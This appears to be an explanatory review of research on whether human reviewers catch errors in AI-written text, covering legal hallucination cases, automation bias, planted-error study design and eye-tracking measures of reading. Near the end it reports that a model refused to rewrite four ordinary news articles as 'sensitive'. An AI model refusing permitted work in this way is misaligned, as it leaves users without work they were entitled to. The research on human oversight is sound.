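# Do people read AI-generated text closely enough to catch its errors? Eye-tracking and review-behaviour studies

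## What does it take to catch an error in AI-written text, and how are catches counted?

AI language models generally produce fluent text and code, but they sometimes invent sources, misstate facts or write code that fails in untested cases. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person checks the output and can correct or reject it. Researchers in human-computer interaction, medicine and software engineering test how well this works by recording what reviewers look at and do, and by counting how many known mistakes they find.

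A 2026 bankruptcy case shows that AI errors can get through even at a firm with rules for checking them. On April 9 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in New York for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, apologised to the judge in a letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026). He acknowledged that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", which he explained as fabricated citations, misquoted authorities and legal sources that do not exist. Before using AI tools, the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules that taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently. They had not followed those rules, and the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the AI errors, along with some that lawyers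 had apparently made by hand. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted the problem. Earlier that year, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, Boies Schiller's own lawyers had failed to catch invented material that co-counsel had put into a filing against Amazon.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for this review, whoever used the tool. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, cites an Alberta appeal decision that a Calgary lawyer bore ultimate responsibility for false citations in a document a contractor had drafted. Clinics also treat AI-written consultation notes as drafts for the clinician to correct (*For the record*, a literature review). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians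 nearly always needed to edit before sending. In software, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction) stop for the user to approve their actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have almost no tools for it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing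 and border control. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must find. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment moved the main date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AI systems built into products that EU safety law already covers have until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### The stages of checking

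To catch a mistake, a reviewer has to look at the passage that contains it, read it, notice that something seems wrong, find evidence that could show whether it is, judge that evidence correctly, and act on the judgement. If any one of these steps fails, the error gets through.

Sometimes nobody checks the text. In an explanation reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a US federal judge said that an opinion docketed in July 2025 was an early draft. It had skipped all the levels of review that drafts in those chambers normally go through, including software that checks citations.

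People can look at information, or even copy it down, without taking it in. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that making plant operators log instrument readings, a classic way to keep them attentive, worked poorly because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Eye trackers have a similar limitation, since they record where readers look but not what they take in. Omissions are even harder to notice. When a model leaves a symptom out of a draft note, the clinician has no wrong sentence to spot, and *For the record* reports that such gaps may be particularly difficult to identify for that reason.

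The later stages are easiest to see in code, where a test either exposes a fault or does not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants short Python programming tasks and an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty work. Some of the faults were silent defects, which triggered no warning and passed the automatic checks provided, so only the participant's own scrutiny could reveal them. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although cancellations were part of the same task and sensible to test. Entering one approved charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should have been zero and was not. Reading the code closely could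 also reveal it. A reviewer can therefore be suspicious and work hard but still gather evidence that has no bearing on the actual mistake.

Having the right evidence was not always enough to catch or fix an error. In five of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, participants produced output that exposed the defect but failed to see what it meant. In four others, they understood what was wrong but did not repair it.

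People also sometimes fail to correct errors that someone else has found. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which a lawyer filed a "corrected" brief after false citations had come to light. The new version removed quotation marks but kept some of the false statements of law and wrong descriptions of the cited cases, and the lawyer still insisted that the underlying legal points were accurate.

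A reviewer must get through all six stages to catch an error, so modest weaknesses compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer gets through each stage 90% of the time, given success at the one before. The chance of getting through all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so a reviewer who is fairly careful at every stage can still miss almost half the errors.

Real checking doesn't always follow these stages in order. A reader may go straight from a line of code to the fix, or begin to doubt only after finding evidence of an error. Some procedures remove a stage. For example, Sullivan & Cromwell's manual requires lawyers to check every citation, so they don't need to notice that one seems odd. Following this rule takes a lot of work, nearly all of it spent on citations that turn out to be fine, and the rule offers no protection when people under time pressure skip it.

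### Over-reliance and automation bias

Research on why people accept wrong output often uses the terms "over-reliance" and "automation bias". Over-reliance means accepting a particular piece of AI output that is wrong when checking could have revealed the error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, which makes over-reliance more likely. A reviewer who approves a correct draft without reading it has not over-relied on it in this sense, but the same habit will lead to over-reliance when a draft is wrong.

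Before language models existed, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the difficulty of monitoring automated systems in chemical plants and flight decks, where designers had automated the routine work and left a person to watch for trouble. She cited laboratory evidence that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this task impossible. People who only monitor also lose the skills they need to take over, because they don't use them.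 Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to current AI agents and conclude that oversight itself makes the overseer less capable.

Bainbridge's operators are a good but inexact comparison for people reading AI drafts, because the operators had only seconds or minutes to respond to a changing process. A lawyer reading a draft motion can stop to look up a case, so missing an error in a citation is less excusable than missing a reading on a dial. But judging output by whether it looks acceptable is just as much a problem for the lawyer, since language models are especially good at producing text that looks acceptable.

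In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* gave researchers terms for the ways people get automation wrong. It used "misuse" for over-reliance, which it said could lead to both failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Researchers went on to study the two problems separately. Some studied complacency, in which operators stop monitoring a system that usually works. Others studied automation bias, which was first described in aviation and later documented among doctors using decision-support software. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combined the two in a single model centred on attention. The review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. In the stages described above, complacency mainly affects whether a reviewer looks at all,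 while automation bias can also occur later, when the reviewer sees contrary evidence but gives it too little weight.

It is uncertain whether fluent prose makes readers more likely to miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review on AI and clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that confident language strengthens automation bias, but says none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

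### Planted errors

Errors that come to light by accident are a poor basis for measuring how often people catch them. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) mentions a database of AI errors in court filings that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. The database includes only errors that somebody eventually found, and the number that nobody found is unknown. It therefore cannot show what share of errors lawyers catch, or whether it grew because of worse checking, more use of AI or more people looking for errors.

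Researchers test reviewers with planted errors, which are mistakes they put into a text on purpose so that they know whether a reviewer found them. They start with material they have confirmed is correct, introduce mistakes into some items and leave the others alone. Participants review the whole set without knowing which items contain mistakes, and the researchers compare each verdict with the truth. From this they calculate a catch rate, the share of the errors that a reviewer finds, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that a reviewer wrongly marks as mistaken.

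Studies need both faulty and untouched items. A participant who marks every item as faulty has a catch rate of 100% but has shown no ability to tell good from bad, which researchers can measure only by including untouched items. Studies also differ in what they count as a catch. A reviewer might have to say that a draft contains an error, point to the error, or correct it, and each requirement is stricter than the last. Dissanayake and colleagues required a correction, so their headline result counts the four cases in which participants recognised a defect without fixing it as failures. A looser rule would give a higher catch rate for the same behaviour.

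### How overall accuracy hides a failure to check

Combining the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into one score, the percentage of verdicts that are right, can rank a reviewer who reads nothing above one who catches errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 30 contain an error. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% reads them all, catches 12 of the errors, and gives the right verdict on about 93% of the drafts. A colleague who approves all 1,000 without opening one catches no errors but gives the right verdict on 97%.

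| | Reads every draft | Approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found (of 30) | 12 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 18 | 30 |
| Correct drafts wrongly flagged (of 970) | about 48 | 0 |
| Verdicts that are right | about 93% | 97% |

The colleague who approved every draft without reading scores higher on accuracy, because 970 of the drafts are correct and approving everything gets all of them right. If *e* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then reading the drafts is more accurate than approving them all only when *c* × *e* is larger than *f* × (1 − *e*). With the numbers above, the reviewer would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.2% to score higher. Even someone who found all 30 errors would score lower if they wrongly flagged more than 30 correct drafts.

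Accuracy also counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, though they are seldom equally bad. A lawyer who looks up a real case that seemed doubtful loses a few minutes, but an invented case that reaches the judge can do much more harm. Participants who check nothing can still have high overall accuracy, so a study that reports only accuracy doesn't show whether they checked.

A clearer way to report results is to separate the cases by whether the AI was right. Researchers write *q*<sub>0</sub> for the probability that the human is right given that the AI is wrong, and *q*<sub>1</sub> for the probability that the human is right given that the AI is right:

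*q*<sub>0</sub> = P(human right | AI wrong)

*q*<sub>1</sub> = P(human right | AI right)

When the task is to accept or flag a draft, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the catch rate and *q*<sub>1</sub> is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the reviewer in the example has a *q*<sub>0</sub> of 0.40 and a *q*<sub>1</sub> of 0.95. When participants must give their own answer, a high *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder to reach, because they must reject the AI's wrong answer and find the right one. Overall accuracy is the average of *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub>, weighted by how often the AI is wrong and how often it is right.

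That weighting can conceal large changes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study with 416 raters and nearly 4,000 questions from work such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. They took the most common choice among three raters as the human answer to each question. Without help, the humans were right 62.5% of the time. With AI assistance that broke the question into smaller parts and suggested answers to most of them, accuracy rose to 64.5%. But on the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while it rose by 11.5 points on the larger number of questions the model got right. With a second kind of help, a shortlist of candidate answers with reasons, overall accuracy barely moved (61.7%) while *q*<sub>0</sub> fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues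 caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. Even so, anyone looking only at the totals would have missed that people were correcting far fewer of the model's mistakes.

An experiment with radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, shows the same split by level of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than not. Almost all the benefit of experience was therefore in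 *q*<sub>0</sub>.

### What planted errors leave uncertain

Researchers partly control how hard a planted error is to catch. An invented mistake may be more obvious or subtler than anything a current model would produce, which changes the catch rate. Difficulty is hard to predict even with a trial run. In the programming study, participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the billing task and in 8% of attempts at another task, a gap that had not appeared in piloting. The average across tasks depends on the defects chosen, and a different set might have doubled or halved it.

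Using mistakes that a model made by itself avoids this problem but creates others. Someone has to establish the right answers independently, and answer keys contain errors too. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the key. They also chose tasks that the models they screened often got wrong, because a test with few errors shows little about how people handle them.

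Planted errors are frequent for the same practical reason. At a natural rate of 3%, a participant would have to review 1,000 drafts to meet 30 errors, and few experiments have the budget for that. The radiologists met a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases. In the programming study, the agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks, including two where a failed check revealed the fault. The arithmetic of *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> does not depend on the error rate, but reviewers' behaviour may well depend on it, since attention tends to slacken when errors are rare.

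Participants may also guess that errors have been planted. Those in the programming study saw how their first solutions had done before they started the second round. One checked more thoroughly after failing a task, which they later said "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Across the group, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, though practice and differences between the tasks may account for part of the rise. Few people at work have reason to suspect that someone has tampered with a draft, but they usually have something to lose if it is wrong. Another participant in the study admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes.

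## What can eye tracking, activity logs and questionnaires show about how closely someone read?

The catch rate does not show why reviewers missed a planted error. They may never have reached the passage, or they may have read it twice and seen nothing wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers record what people do during the review. Eye tracking is the most direct method, logs of typing and clicking cost less, and questionnaires cost the least.

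### How a screen-mounted eye tracker works

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina. They have to look almost directly at a long word to read it, so where they look is a good guide to which words they are reading.

In most studies of on-screen reading, the eye tracker sits just below the monitor. It shines invisible infrared light on the eyes and films them. The light makes a small bright spot on the cornea, called the corneal reflection (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*). When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this spot, and software works out the direction of gaze from the gap between them.

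Eyes differ in shape, so each session starts with a calibration. The participant looks at several targets, often five, while the software matches camera measurements to points on the screen. The participant then looks at targets again so that the researchers can validate the estimates. Accuracy is the distance between the estimated and true positions, and precision is how tightly the estimates cluster while the eye holds still. A precise tracker can still be inaccurate, for example by placing a tight cluster of points one line too low.

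An eye tracker records gaze position many times a second. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used a 60 Hz device to record 32 software practitioners reviewing code. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded 36 people at 120 Hz as they used search pages topped by an AI summary. Reading laboratories often use 500 or 1,000 Hz, and the guide *From zero to lab* recommends at least 200 Hz for general cognitive research. At 60 Hz, samples are 16.7 milliseconds (ms) apart. A saccade within a line of text lasts about 30 ms, so the tracker records only about two samples of it and can only roughly time the fixations on either side. This imprecision matters when researchers measure single fixations, but hardly matters when they add up the seconds someone spent on a block of code.

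### From gaze points to fixations

A raw eye-tracking recording is a long list of times and screen coordinates. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes how software groups these samples into fixations and saccades, then matches the fixations to areas of interest, which can be as small as a word or as large as a panel.

Two kinds of filter group gaze samples into fixations and saccades. A dispersion filter counts a run of samples as a fixation if they stay within a small window, often about half a degree of visual angle across, for long enough. A velocity filter calculates gaze speed and classifies the fast stretches as saccades. Jakobi and colleagues warn that the start and end of a fixation can vary greatly with the algorithm and its settings.

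One of those settings is the minimum duration of a fixation, and researchers don't agree on it. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026), a study of how beginners read code, notes that there is no standard and that popular guidelines run from 100 to 300 ms. It uses 200 ms, as does *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026). Khojah and colleagues also define a fixation as lasting more than 200 ms, and take it as a sign that the reader is processing the content and not just looking at it. *One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018), a study of ordinary prose, sets the minimum at 50 ms.

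A 200 ms minimum fixation length discards a lot of normal reading. The average fixation in Allawati and colleagues' study lasted about 232 ms. If durations followed a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 90 ms (an invented but plausible figure), about 36% of fixations would fall below 200 ms. The true share is probably higher, because a few very long fixations pull the average above the typical value. Skimmers make slightly shorter fixations than other readers, so the filter removes more of theirs and can make a skimmed paragraph look barely glanced at. Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the same cut-off applies to everyone.

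### What each measure indicates

Most studies draw on the same set of measures. *EyeLiveMetrics* (2026) presents a tool that analyses reading on web pages in real time and calculates many of these measures for every word.

| Measure | What it records | Usual interpretation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in an area | Attention, or difficulty | Longer passages attract more; the count depends on the filter |
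| Fixation duration | Length of a single fixation, usually averaged | Processing effort | Rare words lengthen it, and mind wandering may too |
| Total time on an area | Sum of all fixations there | How long the reader studied it | Confusion and interest also add time |
| Skipped words | Share of words with no fixation | Skimming or inattention | Good readers skip many short words |
| Regressions | Jumps back to earlier text | Rereading to sort out a problem | They don't show whether the reader solved it |
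| Saccade length | Distance between successive fixations | Short for close inspection, long for scanning | Jumping back to reread can lengthen it |
| Time to first fixation | Delay before the gaze enters an area | How readily the area draws attention | Areas lower on the page usually come later |
| Pupil size | Change in diameter from a baseline | Mental effort | Brightness changes it too |

The total time someone spends looking at an area is probably the best sign that they checked it. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which the time reviewers spent fixating on buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. Even this correlation is ambiguous, because a reviewer who has spotted a bug has a reason to keep looking at it.

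Readers can often identify a short word while looking at its neighbour, so a missing fixation on "not" is poor evidence that they overlooked it. Strukelj and Niehorster summarise research showing that proficient readers of English skip about a third of all words. The chance of a skip is about 76% for a word of one or two letters, 42% for four letters and 5% for nine or ten. But readers can also skip too readily. In one experiment that Strukelj and Niehorster cite, they often skipped "the" even where it was ungrammatical.

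Pupil size has been less useful than hoped. Allawati and colleagues found that it changed by nearly the same relative amount when people looked at the AI summary as when they looked at the ordinary results, and that it did not differ significantly between simpler and more complex search tasks.

### How accurately a tracker can place the gaze

Manufacturers and researchers give accuracy as an angle. To convert it into a distance on the screen, multiply the viewing distance by the tangent of the angle. Allawati and colleagues seated people 65 cm from the screen and required a calibration accuracy of 0.5 to 0.8 degrees:

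65 cm × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.57 cm

65 cm × tan(0.8°) ≈ 0.91 cm

Letters in ordinary screen text are roughly 2 to 2.5 mm wide, so an error of half a degree spans two or three letters. An error that size can assign a fixation to the wrong word, particularly when the words are short.

Vertical errors do more harm. The simplest software assigns each fixation to the nearest line, so an error of more than half the line spacing moves it to the wrong one. With lines 1 cm apart, which is generous for a screen, an error of half a degree is enough to do this, and 0.8 degrees is nearly a whole line. Strukelj and Niehorster left a blank line between lines of text, which were then about 1.7 cm apart, so fixations with errors of up to about 0.85 cm would still be assigned to the right line. But they accepted calibrations with an offset of up to 1 degree, or about 1.05 cm at their viewing distance, so a participant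 near that limit could still have had fixations assigned to the wrong line.

Manuals often give better figures than this. *Quantitative comparison of a mobile and a stationary video-based eye-tracker* lists stated accuracies of 0.25 to 0.5 degrees for four common laboratory models. Trackers can perform worse in use than their specifications state, and *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* notes that attempts to reproduce the advertised precision of some trackers have failed.

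Software can correct some errors in matching fixations to lines of text. In *Sure About That Line?*, Kaltenberger, Chen and colleagues (2026) match fixations to lines by combining the distance to each line with expectations about how people read. By default, their program assigns an 85% probability to the next fixation staying on the same line, 10% to it moving down one line and 3% to it going back one line. It leaves doubtful fixations unassigned. They report that correction by hand still works better than algorithms. Expectations based on ordinary reading may also be a poor fit for checking, since a reviewer may keep jumping between a claim and a list of references.

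Tracking error matters more when the area of interest is small. A tracker with an error of 0.8 degrees can easily show whether someone looked at an AI summary or at the search results below it, but it can't reliably show whether they looked at a wrong date in the middle of a dense paragraph. One of Khojah and colleagues' areas of interest was only two lines of code, so this error could distort its figures more than those for their 25-line block.

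Webcam tracking is cheaper and lets people take part from home, but it uses an ordinary image of the face, without the infrared reflection. Kaltenberger and colleagues consider reliable tracking of individual characters infeasible outside the laboratory. *Leveraging Human Reading Behavior for Keyphrase Extraction* (2026) collected character-level data by webcam anyway, and dealt with the noise by averaging across readers and discarding any character for which more than half the readers had no valid data. Such averages can show which parts of a text held a group's attention, but not whether a particular reviewer read a given sentence. Webcams are better suited to tracking attention to large regions. In a student pilot study, Reed (*LLM-Supported Decisions*, 2026) used a webcam to measure how much people looked at AI guidance while judging whether web addresses were safe.

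### Careful reading, skimming and spell checking

Strukelj and Niehorster asked 60 native Swedish speakers to read 146-word pages in four ways: normally, very thoroughly, quickly for the gist, and looking for spelling errors. After each page, they answered five multiple-choice questions. The table compares the other three ways of reading with normal reading. The percentages for time, fixations and saccades are approximate conversions from the study's logarithmic models.

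| Compared with normal reading | Thorough reading | Skimming | Spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the page | 32% longer | 43% shorter | 29% longer |
| Average fixation | No clear difference | 3% shorter | 9% longer |
| Saccade length | 6% longer | 9% longer | 15% shorter |
| Leftward saccades (23.4% in normal reading) | 24.2%, no clear difference | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Comprehension score, out of 5 | 0.35 higher | 0.69 lower | 0.72 lower |

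The participants who checked spelling were the most careful readers by most of the gaze measures. They read slowly, looked at each word for a long time and moved ahead in small steps, but they did about as badly on the questions as the skimmers. Someone who proofreads an AI draft for typing mistakes could therefore appear careful in an eye-tracking recording and still have little idea whether the draft's claims are true. The pages contained no spelling errors, so the experiment can't show whether this way of reading would have caught any.

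The saccade results also cast doubt on the common use of saccade length to measure thoroughness. Khojah and colleagues, for example, treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer inspection. But Strukelj and Niehorster's thorough readers made longer saccades than normal readers, even though they understood more. The longer saccades probably came from rereading, which takes long jumps up and down the page. Code may differ from prose, but short saccades were far more typical of people checking spelling than of people reading to understand.

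These are differences between group averages, and some are tiny. A 3% difference on a 232 ms fixation is about 7 ms, which is too small to show whether a particular person skimmed a particular page.

*Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Hadar and Berzak, 2024) used eye-movement recordings from 360 adults reading paragraphs from Guardian articles. Half of them saw a question before each paragraph and could look for the answer, while the other half had to be ready for any question. The study tested how accurately individual recordings could be matched to the right group, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reading speed alone gave 59% accuracy, and nine averaged measures of fixations and saccades gave only 61.5%. A model that received each fixation in order, along with the words of the paragraph, reached 90%, and 88% when both the reader and the paragraph were new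 to it. With only the first 5% of the fixations, about a second and a half of reading, it was already right 78% of the time.

Most of the useful information was therefore in which words people looked at and in what order, and averages lose this detail. Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, went further and tried to identify the question a reader was trying to answer. They report considerable success in picking it out from several candidates, and some progress in reconstructing it from scratch. A similar method might one day show whether a reviewer was looking for a particular fact, but that wouldn't establish that they found it. The method would also need its own training data from people reviewing drafts, and the recordings behind these results were made with research-grade equipment while people read short newspaper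 paragraphs.

### Mindless reading

In mindless reading, a form of mind wandering, the eyes keep moving along the lines while the reader thinks about something else. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* explains that researchers study it by interrupting readers at intervals to ask whether their attention was on the text, or by asking them to report whenever they notice it drifting. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that readers' minds wander for around 20 to 40% of reading time.

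Mézière and colleagues combined 16 datasets to test whether eye movements reveal mind wandering during reading. Only two of the 11 measures they could compare differed reliably. Readers skipped more words and made fewer fixations per word when their minds wandered. Total reading time, average fixation duration and regressions did not differ reliably, but several of these comparisons used few datasets and may have missed real differences. On average, fixations and reading times were longer during mind wandering, though not reliably so, and an observer could easily mistake this for extra care.

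Even the two positive results need some caution. The larger one, for fixations per word, came from four datasets. In two of them, expert raters judged who was mind wandering by looking at pictures of the eye movements, so part of any difference in eye movements between mind wanderers and other readers comes from how the raters sorted them. The difference in skipping was small, and two of its seven datasets have the same problem.

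Computer models that combine many gaze measures have detected mind wandering better than chance, with accuracies of 59 to 74% in the studies that Mézière and colleagues cite. That is too low to confirm that a particular reviewer was paying attention. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, gaze did not reliably distinguish the defects people caught from those they missed.

### Time, keystrokes and clicks

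Measuring how long someone spends on a draft requires no special equipment, and a very short time can rule out close reading. In the recordings that Shubi and colleagues used, paragraphs averaged about 109 words and took about 24 seconds to read, or roughly 270 words a minute. At that pace a 1,000-word draft takes nearly four minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after 30 seconds has not read it all.

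A long time is harder to interpret, because it can include time the reviewer spent on something else, such as answering a message. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Even so, time on task was one of the best signs of success in their experiment. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

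In the keystroke logs, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed, the amount of text deleted and the distance the cursor moved did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Participants may have been reading the code or thinking through the requirements when they paused, but a keystroke log can't show whether they were paying attention to the task.

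Edit logs record only the changes a reviewer makes. If a correct draft comes back unchanged, the log can't distinguish a reviewer who checked every line from one who never opened it. Even a large number of edits is weak evidence of close reading if they only change commas.

Clicks on sources are more specific, because opening a cited page is a step towards checking a claim, but they miss checking that doesn't need a click. Some of Allawati and colleagues' participants wrote that they had compared the AI summary with the ordinary search results, which they could do from the extracts on the same page. A click also doesn't show whether the reader found the relevant passage. The experiment can't show how often people follow the links inside an AI summary, because the researchers removed them to simplify the eye tracking.

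### Hidden checks and self-reports

Researchers can also test attention directly by hiding something in the text that a reader should react to, such as an odd instruction or a nonsensical sentence. In one of the datasets that Mézière and colleagues analysed, Schad and colleagues had people read stories containing errors ranging from wrong words to gibberish, and treated an overlooked error as a sign of mindless reading. Such a check gives firm evidence about one spot in the text and much weaker evidence about the rest, and the result depends on how hard the check is to notice.

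Asking people how carefully they read is the easiest method, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were that the program met all the requirements. These ratings were almost useless as a warning of missed defects. Of the 43 tasks in which a silent defect remained and the participant gave a rating, 34 (79%) received a 4 or 5 out of 5.

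Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants rated their checking higher on tasks where they had spent longer and run the code more often than they usually did. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants who generally gave high ratings did not generally check more than those who gave low ones. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so having just found a bug may have raised their ratings.

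Self-reports and gaze data sometimes disagree, and it isn't always clear which to believe. Many reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' study said they went through code more thoroughly when it was labelled as AI-generated. Eye tracking showed that they spent longer on that code but that their saccade length didn't change, and Khojah and colleagues concluded that these reviews were longer but not more thorough. However, thorough readers in Strukelj and Niehorster's study also took longer without shortening their saccades, so the reviewers may have been more thorough, as they said. Allawati and colleagues found no significant link between gaze and a standard engagement questionnaire, which asked about matters such as usability and focused attention.

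### What a gaze recording can establish

Eye tracking is much better at showing that someone did not read a passage than that they did. If a tracker was working properly and recorded no fixations in a paragraph, the person almost certainly did not read it in detail. This inference requires that the paragraph be clearly larger than the tracker's error, that the recording have no long gaps, and that the filter did not discard short fixations. It fails for a single short word, because a reader can read one without looking directly at it.

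Fixations on a passage show that the reader had a chance to take it in, but not that they understood or checked it. If a reviewer misses a planted error, an eye-tracking recording can show whether they looked at the passage containing it. If they did look, they could have gone wrong at any later stage. To find out which, researchers need other evidence, such as the tests the reviewer ran or the sources they opened.

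## Do people read AI-written text differently from human-written text?

Most people read AI-written text for information, such as an answer in a search summary or the news in an article, rather than to look for errors. Reviewers probably bring some of the same habits to a draft, so how much attention people give AI text when nobody has asked them to check it is relevant to review. Studies that recorded people's eye movements or predicted reading times by computer have found conflicting results on whether AI text is easier to read than human text.

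### Imitations of three Danish authors

In *RtR-AI* (2025), Chaudhary Muhammad Aqdus Ilyas and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark and the Royal Danish Academy recorded 13 people reading AI-generated and human-written passages. The team was planning screens that adjust text for people with impaired vision. Developing these screens required a lot of text that test readers had never seen, and the team wanted to know whether AI could supply it.

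*Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing* (Brown, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study that used texts by Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, and imitations by Microsoft's Copilot. The team chose the three authors as examples of easy, medium and difficult reading. Ilyas tried about 60 versions of the prompt asking Copilot for 600-word passages in their styles, and a Cambridge professor of English literature commented on some of the results. Brown reports 12 participants, who each read six short texts, some by the original authors and some by Copilot, and answered comprehension questions. The eye tracker ran at 90 Hz.

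*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 eye-tracking studies, reports that readers made shorter fixations, more fixations per second and longer saccades on AI-written passages than on human-written ones. The share of regressions was similar. Shorter fixations and longer saccades usually go with easier text. However, readers' pupils were slightly larger when they read AI imitations of Andersen and Blixen than when they read the originals, which could mean that the imitations took more effort.

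The AI passages had shorter sentences and fewer long words than the originals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of simpler prose. A plain-language rewrite of Kierkegaard by a person might have produced the same eye movements. The higher fixation rate adds little evidence, because more fixations fit into a second when each one is shorter. Participants also answered comprehension questions, but Resulbegoviq and colleagues note that the results were not reported, so it is unclear how well participants understood the AI passages compared with the originals.

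### News articles and their AI rewrites

The second comparison used a much newer model and far more text, but no new readers. For *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (October 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words while keeping all the facts. It refused four articles as sensitive, which left 496 pairs of originals and rewrites.

Cekini and colleagues then estimated how long people would take to read each version. Their program was trained on earlier eye-tracking recordings of people reading Guardian articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopaedic texts. It predicts the average total time readers will spend looking at each word.

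| | Human article | AI rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 511 words | 496 words | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time, whole article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Average word length | 4.95 characters | 5.25 characters | +6.1% |
| Average word frequency in English | 0.0073 | 0.0067 | −7.6% |
| Average surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |

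The rewrites should take slightly less time to read because they are shorter, but each word should take slightly more. Both differences are statistically significant but very small. A reader would save about a second and a half for every two minutes of reading. Both differences also varied a lot between articles. The change in total time had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so if the changes followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten rewrites would take longer to read than the original.

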